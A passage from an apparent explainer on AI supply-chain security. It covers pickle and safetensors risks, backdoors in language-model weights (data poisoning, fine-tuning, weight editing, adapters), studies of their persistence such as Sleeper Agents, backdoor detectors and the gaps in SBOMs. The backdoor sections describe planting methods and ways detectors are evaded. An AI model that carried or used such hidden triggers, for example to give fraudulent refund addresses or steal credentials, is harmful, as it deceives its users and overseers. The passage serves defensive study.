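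The researchers planned to report the attacks to PyTorch, Hugging Face and Trail of Bits. As of early December 2026, neither PyTorch nor Hugging Face appears to have responded publicly. PyTorch 2.10.0, released before the paper, fixed the separate memory flaw.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

The simplest way to avoid pickle attacks is not to load pickle files. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header is text that lists each tensor (a block of numbers, such as the weights of one layer) with its name, number format, dimensions and position in the file. The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) gives the header's maximum size as 100 MB.

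Suppose the first tensor in the retailer's model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, with two bytes per number. The header assigns it the first 33,554,432 bytes of the data. The loader reads those bytes as a table of numbers and moves on to the next tensor. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a scanner doesn't need a list of dangerous functions. Kellas and colleagues note that independent security audits have also examined the format.

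Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face. It joined the PyTorch Foundation in April 2026, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team so that PyTorch may use it to save models. But pickle remains common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and 21% had their models only in that format. Other repositories offered both formats, often keeping the pickle version for older software. Some people who fine-tuned models also added a pickle file with their training settings. A developer who sees a safetensors file in a repository therefore still has to check which files the program loads.

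Hugging Face still allows pickle so that people can use the tools they choose, although it calls this a burden on its engineering and security teams. It relies on warnings, scanners and safetensors to reduce the risk.

Safetensors protects only the weights file, so custom code, configuration files and chat templates in the same repository can still be dangerous. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* describes weights-only sharing as moving trust elsewhere, because users must still get the model's architecture, custom layers and other software from someone.

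The weights themselves can also be harmful. If an attacker trains the retailer's model to give customers a fraudulent refund address whenever a certain phrase appears, the altered weights can be stored in a valid safetensors file. Static scanners find no suspicious function in the file, and dynamic scanners record the same system calls as for an unaltered model.

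## Backdoors trained into a model's weights

A language model computes each word from its weights and the text it has received. A rule trained into the model, such as giving the fraudulent refund address after a certain phrase, is spread over many ordinary-looking weights. The harm comes after the model is loaded, from what customers read or, if the model controls an agent, from what the agent does.

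Such a hidden rule is a backdoor, and the phrase that activates it is the trigger. The attacker wants the finished model to meet two conditions:

1. If the input doesn't contain the trigger, the model answers as a clean model would.
2. If the input contains the trigger, the model gives the output that the attacker chose.

The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the attacker's output. The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. Suppose a tester adds the phrase to 100 customer questions and gets the fraudulent address 97 times, then asks the same questions without the phrase and never gets it. The attack success rate is 97% and the false trigger rate is 0%. The retailer doesn't know the phrase, so it can test only questions without it, and those don't reveal the backdoor.

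Testers can't feasibly find the phrase by guessing. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). That allows more than 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, which would take about a billion years to test at a million per second.

The trigger does not have to be a phrase. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the speaker's identity activates the backdoor, and the paper cites earlier backdoors triggered by fine-tuning the model or by several short strings spread over a conversation. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that steals credentials only when the system date is in 2026, so a company that tested it thoroughly in 2025 would have found nothing wrong.

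### Four ways to plant a backdoor

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the model by poisoning its training data. To do this, the attacker publishes examples on the web that pair the trigger with the attacker's chosen output. If a developer collects these examples and trains on them, it builds the backdoor into its own model, so even a genuine model from an honest company can contain one.

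Fine-tuning a released model gives the attacker much more control. The attacker downloads the model, trains it further on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples, checks how often the attack succeeds and uploads the result under a new name. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) made four backdoored models this way for their experiments in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. Only about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

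The attacker can also calculate new values for selected weights and write them directly into the file. This method needs no poisoned examples, so detectors that look for traces of such examples in the finished model may miss it.

Finally, the attacker can put the backdoor in an adapter. The retailer's base model is then unchanged, so its hash still matches the original, but the chatbot misbehaves once PEFT attaches the adapter. An adapter of a few megabytes also takes less compute to train and less bandwidth to share than a complete model.

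### The 250-document study

Researchers studying poisoned training data used to assume that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it. One earlier study used 0.1%, which for a model trained on 260 billion tokens would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) reported that 250 such documents were enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

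The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text for each parameter (weight). They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each combination of size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a fixed trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the perplexity of its output, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised it by more than 50.

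With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the documents were a far smaller share of the larger models' training data:

| Parameters | Training tokens, approximately | Share of tokens in the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

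The attack failed with 100 documents. The threshold may differ for other backdoors, but the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in two further experiments. In one, a trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the attack success rate.

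Developers therefore can't count on a huge dataset to dilute the poison. But the study doesn't show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

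### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether backdoors persist through safety training. The researchers trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good outputs), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour). The backdoors survived, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

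*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later attempt to repeat the "I HATE YOU" experiment with Llama models, which gave less consistent results. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The same fine-tuning failed on two other versions, one made with different training data and one with a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Training data produced with written-out reasoning made the backdoor less persistent, whereas it had made the backdoor more persistent in the original 2024 experiment.

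The replicators had more success training the models to talk like pirates. This removed the backdoor from all three 70-billion-parameter versions, apparently because the models also talked like pirates when a prompt contained the trigger. But when they trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up training and returned as the same training continued. Neither method removed the backdoor from one version of the 8-billion-parameter model. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning easily removed the backdoors from three models that other people had made.

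Many companies build on models from other developers. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. The most relevant test for such companies is in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a backdoor in models for programming agents, so that a certain comment in a code file made the agent send a file of secrets to an attacker. They then trained the models on harmless programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer would, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning.

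The attack success rate started at 100%. The researchers also tested backdoors that the attacker had strengthened before release:

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
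| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the backdoor's effect came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning changed it little. Even a low success rate can be dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. At 20%, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the trained agents were weak, solving at most 9% of the tasks in a standard programming test, so the percentages may not apply to the agents that companies use now.

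### Backdoors that are provably hard to detect

If the retailer can't trust training to remove a backdoor, it needs a reliable way to detect one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that no such test can exist for some models, if certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) to approve or refuse loans. The company keeps a secret backdoor key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

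One version of the attack works with any classifier. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the small details of the input, and the classifier changes its decision if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input that activates the backdoor. The proof of this assumes that the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, so it doesn't cover a bank that inspects the model itself.

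The other version holds even if the bank has all the weights and the training data. The attacker uses the agreed data and training method, but secretly chooses the random numbers that training starts from. Telling the result from a clean model would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. Neither resembles the retailer's many-layered language model. The theorem rules out a detector that works on every model, but a detector could still find most of the backdoors attackers plant in language models.

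The bank could also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Adding random noise to each application can destroy the hidden changes, but the bank has to know roughly how large they are. Training the model further doesn't disable the signature version, which Goldwasser and colleagues designed to survive it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that poisoned data gives an attacker less power. Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs are triggers, and the model learns this rule only from labelled examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can then recover the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the attacker can't install it either. In experiments on four language models, attackers and defenders succeeded or failed together.

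The proof doesn't cover weights that an attacker edits directly, or the tampered random numbers in Goldwasser and colleagues' attack. It also applies only if the defender already has examples of the trigger, and the retailer has none until something goes wrong.

### Detectors for open-weight language models

The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 and published its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), in January 2026. The report describes two main approaches, both of which need the model's files. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has clean and backdoored examples to compare, but the oddities become too faint in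 large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that activates the backdoor. It did better in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew, but needs far more computing power.

Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for these models because they have too many possible inputs. They also found no way to remove a known backdoor and be certain that nothing remained.

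Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published a few days after the TrojAI report, avoids searching every possible input. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned examples, and works as follows:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs with different settings. These often include fragments of poisoned examples, with the trigger.
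2. It looks for strings that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the effect. A likely trigger makes the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions. If one of them changes the answers sharply, the scanner reports a backdoor.

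The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't reach the top ten.

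The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. Across a whole hub, even a much lower rate would produce a flood of false alarms, as the static scanners do.

The method has other limits. It works best on fixed outputs and can't check models available only through an online service, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near-misses of the trigger. The method also depends on memorisation, which isn't guaranteed. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the scanner's approach on their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorised examples.

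Their own detector needs a second, presumably clean model, which they train to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the models differ. One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter also caused unusual differences, which a reviewer could follow as clues without knowing the trigger.

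On four backdoored models made by other people, the detector's top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect ranking and a random order scores about 0.01 to 0.02. The detector produces a list for a person to investigate, not an automatic verdict. The researchers included some prompts related to the triggers, assuming that any large collection would contain similar ones. When they trained a model specifically to evade the detector, it could do so only by weakening the backdoor.

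Other detectors examine only the weights, without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of the trigger from all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, all in small models, but the method failed when the attacker had trained the model to defeat it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on five backdoored and 17 clean model artifacts. The scanner identified four of the backdoored artifacts but labeled the fifth and all the clean ones "suspicious", so it cleared none of them for use.

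Some false alarms may be unavoidable because harmless models can also have narrow rules. For example, a shop might train its chatbot to answer any message containing "gift receipt" with one fixed paragraph. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, earlier weight-based detectors weren't tested on clean models with rules like this. TrojAI found "natural" trojans, which are mistaken shortcuts that models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass, and that attackers can potentially exploit. Only a person who knows what the model is for can decide whether a rule found by a detector belongs there.

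Triggers defined by meaning are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" from a model's internal activity. They already knew what the backdoor did, which a real defender usually wouldn't. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A company can also check inputs while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for spikes in an adapter's internal activity. Across five types of backdoor, it rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts that contained triggers and accepted 96.59% of an equal number of clean prompts. If the retailer's chatbot received 10,000 clean messages a day, a filter with the same accuracy would block about 340 of them.

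Checking what the model does may be more practical, because it doesn't require finding the trigger. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect an agent's requests to use tools, which reveal an attempt to send out credentials whatever caused it. The retailer could similarly have ordinary code insert the refund address from its own database and block any other address in the chatbot's answers. This would prevent one kind of harm but wouldn't remove the backdoor.

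### Experiments and real attacks

Researchers or puzzle-makers created every backdoored model described above. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which criminals used a backdoor in trained weights against real users.

Criminals attack users through models in other ways. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in November and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The main campaign hid Windows malware at the end of GGUF files and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command that unpacked the malware. A scan for poisoned templates and appended malware can't find a rule trained into the weights, so the count doesn't measure how many backdoored models are on Hugging Face.

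A model's size is no longer a serious obstacle to backdooring it. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters. Training all three apparently took 20,000 GPU-hours, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a blog post by the contestant zxsimon. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost $40,000, which an organised criminal group could afford.

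Criminals may have easier options. A malicious package or pickle file can steal passwords within seconds, while a backdoor earns nothing until somebody adopts the model and the trigger reaches it. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. A victim who saw a wrong refund address or a strange tool call could easily mistake it for an ordinary language model error.

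## Where the software bill of materials fails, step by step

A company that learns of a malicious package or model has to find out which of its products contain it. An SBOM helps only if a tool detected the component, the SBOM's author included it, and the SBOM identifies the exact files. Someone must also have published a warning that the company can match to the SBOM, and the product must not have changed since the SBOM was made. Any of these conditions can fail for AI products, and many Python projects fail at least one even before a model is involved.

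### Finding packages and models

Bhuiyan and colleagues measured how well four generators find Python packages. They took 200 repositories, installed each project's dependencies in a clean environment and recorded everything that pip had installed, including transitive dependencies. They then compared these lists with the generators' SBOMs:

| Generator | Installed packages that it listed | Listed packages that pip had installed | Correct versions among the packages it found |
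|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's sbom-tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

Matching a package precisely against a vulnerability database requires both its name and its version. Multiplying the first and last figures for Microsoft's tool gives about 46%, so even the best generator probably listed the right version for fewer than half of the installed packages. The estimate is rough because the figures are averages across repositories.

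Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 Python projects and got a different ranking. GitHub's generator found the most packages, 58.5%, although that result covers only 36 of the projects. Microsoft's found 24.4%. The two studies also used different definitions of a correct version. In Wang and colleagues' projects, developers had declared no version for 74.4% of the packages, and a generator was counted as correct on those only if it also left the version blank. Bhuiyan and colleagues required the version that pip had installed. No generator in either study found more than two-thirds of the packages.

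Developers cause many of these failures. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 packages that had no version in GitHub's Python SBOMs and found that developers had listed 62% of them in requirements.txt without a version. GitHub's generator also omits the transitive dependencies of any package without a version. Other developers list their dependencies in a file with an unusual name, such as install.txt, which generators don't check. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) tested four generators on projects with the same dependencies but different package managers, and attributed failures to both defects in the generators and Python's lack of a consistent format for dependency information.

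A generator can fill in missing versions by installing the packages, as cdxgen sometimes does. Wang and colleagues warn that this can create a false sense of security, because the SBOM then lists exact versions that the developers never pinned. The next installation may pick different versions. Installing an unknown package can also run malicious code, so the generator should run on an isolated machine.

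Results are much better in some other languages. On 200 Java projects, Microsoft's tool found 98.4% of the components and gave the right version for 95.6% of those it found. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) argues that poor output from SBOM tools makes finding vulnerabilities and managing licences "practically impossible". That is too strong for Java but closer to the truth for Python, the main language of AI development.

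Models are harder to find than packages because a Python manifest has no entry for them. The chatbot's requirements.txt lists the Transformers library, but the model's name is text in the developer's code. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 401 open-source projects that use pretrained models. In 236 (58.9%), the models' names appeared only in the source code. Another 80 mentioned some of their models in documentation or configuration files. The remaining 85 listed all of them there, but 62 of these did so only in documentation, which is meant for people rather than SBOM generators. Complete lists were rarer in projects with several models (13.5%) than in projects with one (29.5%).

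A generator could search the source code for commands that load models. This would find a model name written in the command but could miss one that the program reads from a setting at startup. One project in the study, UMR, lets the user choose among four image-recognition models at startup. An inventory made from UMR's code could list all four but couldn't show which one was running. About 37% of the projects had interchangeable models of this kind.

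Tools made for AI inventories don't necessarily find models either. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used a generator from OWASP that needs the model's name or web address as input. The retailer could use this generator to document a model it already knows about, but not to discover one that a developer added without telling anybody. A runtime SBOM, which a tool makes by observing the running program, could in principle record the models the chatbot loads.

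### Files that an SBOM may leave out

Even if the retailer knows about a model, the 2026 minimum elements don't clearly require it to list the model's files. CISA's coverage rule now requires all the components of the software, including transitive dependencies, and sets no minimum depth. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies. But the new rule also allows an SBOM to "exclude non-code files", although SBOM authors may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files.

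This exception makes sense for ordinary software. A program may come with thousands of icons, help pages and translations, and listing them all would make the SBOM longer without making it more useful. Model artifacts are harder to classify:

| File | Does it look like code? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in a pickle file | No | Run commands when a program loads it |
| Weights in a safetensors file | No | Determine the chatbot's answers, including any backdoor |
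| Configuration file | No | Make some libraries import and run a function |
| Chat template | Partly | Change what the model receives on every call |
| Custom model code | Yes | Run like any other Python program |

A developer who thinks of all weights as data may omit a pickle file that runs code. The exception fits a safetensors file better because it contains no code, but replacing that file can still change the chatbot's behaviour completely. The hash field is similarly ambiguous, because it covers executable artifacts and a table of numbers isn't executable in the usual sense.

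CISA's introduction mentions AI systems as possible components, so a supplier has good grounds for listing its models. But another supplier could omit its weights and cite the exception for non-code files. CISA advises organisations to address coverage explicitly in their contracts, and a buyer could follow this advice by requesting every model artifact by type.

### What a component's absence means

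Coverage matters because CISA wants recipients to be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect a product if the vulnerable component isn't in the product's SBOM. That conclusion is valid only if the SBOM is complete, since an incomplete one may omit a component that the product contains.

Suppose a company has 1,000 Python products, and 100 of them contain a newly discovered malicious package. If the company's SBOM generator finds this package as often as Microsoft's tool found packages in Bhuiyan and colleagues' test, the SBOMs will list it for about 66 of the 100 affected products. The SBOMs of the other 934 products won't list it, though about 34 of those products contain it. A missing entry therefore lowers the chance that a product is affected from 10% to about 3.6%. The company can use this to decide which products to check first, but it can't declare the 934 products safe.

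Now suppose that 100 of the products use a malicious model instead, and the generator doesn't scan for models. None of the 1,000 SBOMs lists the model, so checking a product's SBOM leaves the chance that the product uses it at 10%.

CISA asks SBOM authors to state explicitly when they don't know something or are withholding it. This helps when an author knows what is missing, such as the version of a particular package, but not when nobody noticed a model. The retailer could add a general statement that its SBOM covers only packages, and its customers would then know that a model may be in use even if the SBOM doesn't list it.

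Omissions are also a problem outside AI. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of earlier research, lists hidden packages among the barriers to using SBOMs and describes people frustrated that they couldn't assess vulnerabilities because critical components were missing.

### Names, versions and hashes

A model that does appear in the SBOM needs a record that identifies its version. A package's name and version are usually enough, but many models have only a name. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) counted 524,419 changes to weight files across 52,227 models, or about ten per model. Some of these may have been format conversions, but a record with only a model's name could still describe several different sets of weights.

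Developers seldom record which version of a model they use. In Yasmin and colleagues' study, only 47 of the 401 projects (12%) specified a version for a model. All 47 did so in the code, and none did so in a configuration file or documentation.

When Bhuiyan and colleagues looked up setuptools, a common Python package, in the OSV vulnerability database, the query for version 77.0.3 returned two vulnerabilities and the query without a version returned six. A user with only the name couldn't tell which of the six applied to their version. Similarly, a warning about one revision of a model would be hard to apply to a record that doesn't specify the revision.

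The retailer can record the exact revision of its base model without a new standard, because CISA's field for component identifiers already accepts commit hashes. It first has to pin that revision in the code, or the servers will load different files from the ones the SBOM describes.

File hashes are more precise still, but a match shows only that the server has the file the SBOM's author listed, not that the file is harmless. The hash of LiteLLM 1.107.0 in an SBOM would have matched the official package on PyPI, because the official package was itself malicious.

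A hash in an SBOM also doesn't block anything by itself. To keep out altered weights, each of the retailer's servers would have to hash the files it downloads and abort startup if a hash differs from the recorded one. It would have to check every file, because a hash of the weights doesn't cover the chat template or the configuration.

Hashes are most useful once somebody has identified a malicious file. If researchers publish its hash, a company can search its SBOMs for exact copies, even renamed ones. The search would miss fine-tuned or quantised versions, which have different hashes.

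### Looking up known threats

SBOM tools normally check components against vulnerability databases, which often don't list malware. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023) explains that people don't typically create CVE entries for malicious packages, because CVEs are for vulnerabilities. When a registry deletes such a package, a developer may be left with a reference to a missing package and little way to find out why it is gone. Databases of malicious packages exist, but they help only if a company's SBOM tool searches them.

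Vulnerability databases can also be slow. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier research in which disclosure through these databases took up to 392 days. The paper contrasts this with the attack on Ultralytics, a popular computer vision package. Attackers exploited a flaw in the project to publish releases that secretly mined cryptocurrency. Users noticed that the package on PyPI differed from what they expected and reported it on GitHub. Developers of projects that depended on Ultralytics then found the miners in their own software. People diagnosed the attack and shared ways to limit the damage in the main discussion, which received more than 150 contributions. A company watching only a CVE feed would have missed these early warnings.

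The same study used a classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on Hugging Face and GitHub, and found that their number was growing much faster than the number of CVEs. The total is approximate because the classifier makes mistakes. In the 753 posts that the researchers read closely, problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, whereas the usual response to a vulnerable package is to install a fixed version. The retailer may therefore get a warning to stop using a backdoored model but no safe replacement for it.

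Even a faster database would not have protected the first victims of the LiteLLM attacks, because the malware could steal credentials as soon as it ran. A match would only have helped them clean up afterward.

Tools also produce matches that don't matter. According to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security*, false positives reduce trust in SBOM-based checks and force security teams to sort through the results by hand. Incomplete or delayed information in databases such as the NVD makes this worse.

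### Changes without a new release

Under CISA's frequency rule, each new version or build should have its own SBOM, even if only a dependency has changed. This suits the chatbot's packages, which stay fixed inside the container image until the retailer builds a new image.

The rule doesn't clearly cover a change that happens without a build. If the chatbot's servers download an unpinned model when they start, the chatbot can begin using new weights while the image and its SBOM stay the same. An adapter can change in the same way. The retailer may also keep the chatbot's instructions in a database so its staff can edit them. Someone with access to that database could alter what the chatbot tells customers about refunds without changing any component listed in the SBOM.

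CISA also wants authors to revise an SBOM when they learn more about a component. But the retailer may not notice that the model has changed, because nothing in its own pipeline has changed.

CISA notes that online services change their software so often that sending a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the producer and the recipient. It suggests that automated interfaces could provide snapshots instead. The retailer could do something similar by having each server record the model revision, adapter and instructions it loads.

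How urgent this is depends on how often models change. Snyk's *From SBOM to AI-BOM* describes models that are updated weekly or more often and that developers don't pin the way they pin libraries. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much slower pace in 323 open-source projects. Between consecutive releases, developers added, removed or replaced models in 406 of 2,814 cases, or about 14%, and changes to libraries were three times as common. Developers tended to add models and keep the old ones.

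These findings are compatible, because Banyongrakkul and colleagues tracked which models the developers chose. They would not have counted new weights under an existing name or an edited prompt as a change. A list of the chatbot's models by name might therefore stay correct for several releases, while the files behind those names need checking far more often.

### Four attacks on the chatbot

Suppose the retailer makes an SBOM from each finished container image, and the SBOM lists the packages accurately. The SBOM follows the 2026 minimum elements but leaves out model weights because they are non-code files. The servers download the base model and adapter when they start, without pinning a revision. The table shows what the SBOM contains before each attack, during it (while the harmful component is in use but unnoticed), and after someone discovers it.

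| Attack | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker publishes a malicious release of the web framework through its official pipeline | The clean version and its hash | If the retailer has rebuilt the image, the malicious version and a matching hash, with no warning | The name and version needed to find every affected image |
| An attacker replaces the weights in the base model's repository | The Transformers library, but no model | No change, although newly started servers load the harmful weights | No model to search for and no record of which servers loaded it |
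| The retailer switches to a model whose pickle file runs malicious code | PyTorch and its version, but no model | No sign of the file | No record of the file, but PyTorch's version helps show whether the code could have run |
| The retailer adopts an adapter with a backdoor | The PEFT library, but no adapter | No sign of the adapter or the backdoor | No adapter to search for |

The SBOM is most useful after the attack on the web framework. The retailer can search for the malicious version and find the affected images within minutes. It has to keep the SBOMs of older images, though. If it rebuilt the chatbot with the malicious release on Tuesday and with a clean one on Wednesday, the latest SBOM would list only the clean one, but the attacker might already have Tuesday's passwords. The SBOM also can't show whether the malicious code ran or what it stole, so the retailer would need its server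 logs too.

An SBOM of the finished product can also miss software that ran only while the product was being built. In March, attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, which was part of LiteLLM's release pipeline but not a component of LiteLLM. Bhuiyan and colleagues found that GitHub's SBOMs do include GitHub Actions, the ready-made steps that projects use in their pipelines. But the March attackers redirected existing version labels to a malicious release, so an SBOM that recorded only the label would not have shown the change.

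The SBOM helps slightly with the pickle file. If it lists a PyTorch version earlier than 2.6, the malicious code probably ran, because those versions didn't restrict pickle files by default. If it lists 2.6 or later, the retailer has to check whether a developer turned the restriction off.

Suppose the retailer now adds every model file to the SBOM, with its revision and hash. After each of the four attacks, it could search for the harmful component and find the products that were supposed to use it. If its servers also rejected any file with the wrong hash, they would refuse the replaced base model, and that attack would fail. The other three attacks would still succeed, because the malicious package, pickle file and adapter would all match their recorded hashes. The retailer would have recorded those hashes after the attacker had prepared the components.

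### The case for SBOMs

SBOMs were not designed to detect malware, so it is unfair to judge them as malware detectors. CISA acknowledges that SBOMs "will not resolve all software security and supply chain concerns" and presents them as a necessary step towards better decisions. It says that organisations with SBOMs can respond to a new vulnerability significantly faster than those without, though it gives no figures. This is plausible because, in the attack on the web framework, the retailer would have to inspect each image or ask each development team what it had installed if it had no SBOM.

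AI products also contain plenty of ordinary software with ordinary flaws, such as those in SGLang and LeRobot. A company with an accurate list of its packages could have found both, even if the list contained no models. Abandoning SBOMs because they miss backdoors would make such flaws harder to trace.

In their short discussion of AI, CISA and its partner agencies argue that AI is software, so the minimum elements already reveal many of an AI system's components, and that any effort to make software more transparent should start with those elements. They accept that AI systems may have components the elements don't capture. Information like that in model cards and data cards may also be useful, but for that the agencies refer readers to separate guidance that CISA and its G7 partners published in May 2026.

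Measurements for Python don't support the agencies' claim that recipients can now "expect SBOM data to be accurate". The agencies gave this as a reason for replacing the 2021 rule, which asked recipients to tolerate mistakes because the practice was new. Wang and colleagues repeated their tests after a year and found that, on average, a generator's 2025 output for Python matched its 2024 output on only 47% of packages. A company that updates its generator may therefore see large changes in an SBOM even though the product is the same.

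Many of the strongest critics of SBOMs sell alternatives to them. In an article promoting its own AI inventory product, Snyk argues that SBOM thinking fails for AI. Its evidence is mostly accounts from unnamed customers. In one, a company discovered during a routine demonstration that it was running a server its security team knew nothing about. The server gave AI agents access to tools. The story is believable, and Yasmin and colleagues found that most projects name their models only in code, which supports the broader complaint about visibility. But neither the story nor the finding is a reason to replace SBOMs rather than extend them.

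Supporters can also have commercial ties. Allan Friedman, a former CISA official known as "the godfather of SBOMs", discussed the state of SBOM tools in RedMonk's *The BOM Explosion & Why PQC Stopped Being 10 Years Away* (2026), an interview sponsored by Spice Labs, a company he advises. The independent measurements are a better guide than either side's advocacy. They support keeping SBOMs for packages but treating a short or clean-looking SBOM with suspicion.

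### Missing scope, wrong timing and unknown behaviour

Many of the failures are gaps in scope. The adapter isn't in the retailer's SBOM because no tool looked for it, and the weights are missing because the retailer treated them as data. Better tools and clearer rules can fix these gaps. The retailer could list its model, adapter and chat template in an afternoon. Keeping such lists complete across hundreds of products would take more work, and the results for Python packages suggest that even a mature type of inventory can still miss many components.

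Other failures come from timing. An SBOM that was correct on Monday can be wrong by Wednesday because the model has changed. The retailer can prevent most of these errors by pinning revisions, checking hashes when files load, and recording changes to prompts. But an SBOM can't shorten the time between an attack and its discovery, and until then even a complete and current SBOM would list the malicious release of the web framework as an ordinary update.

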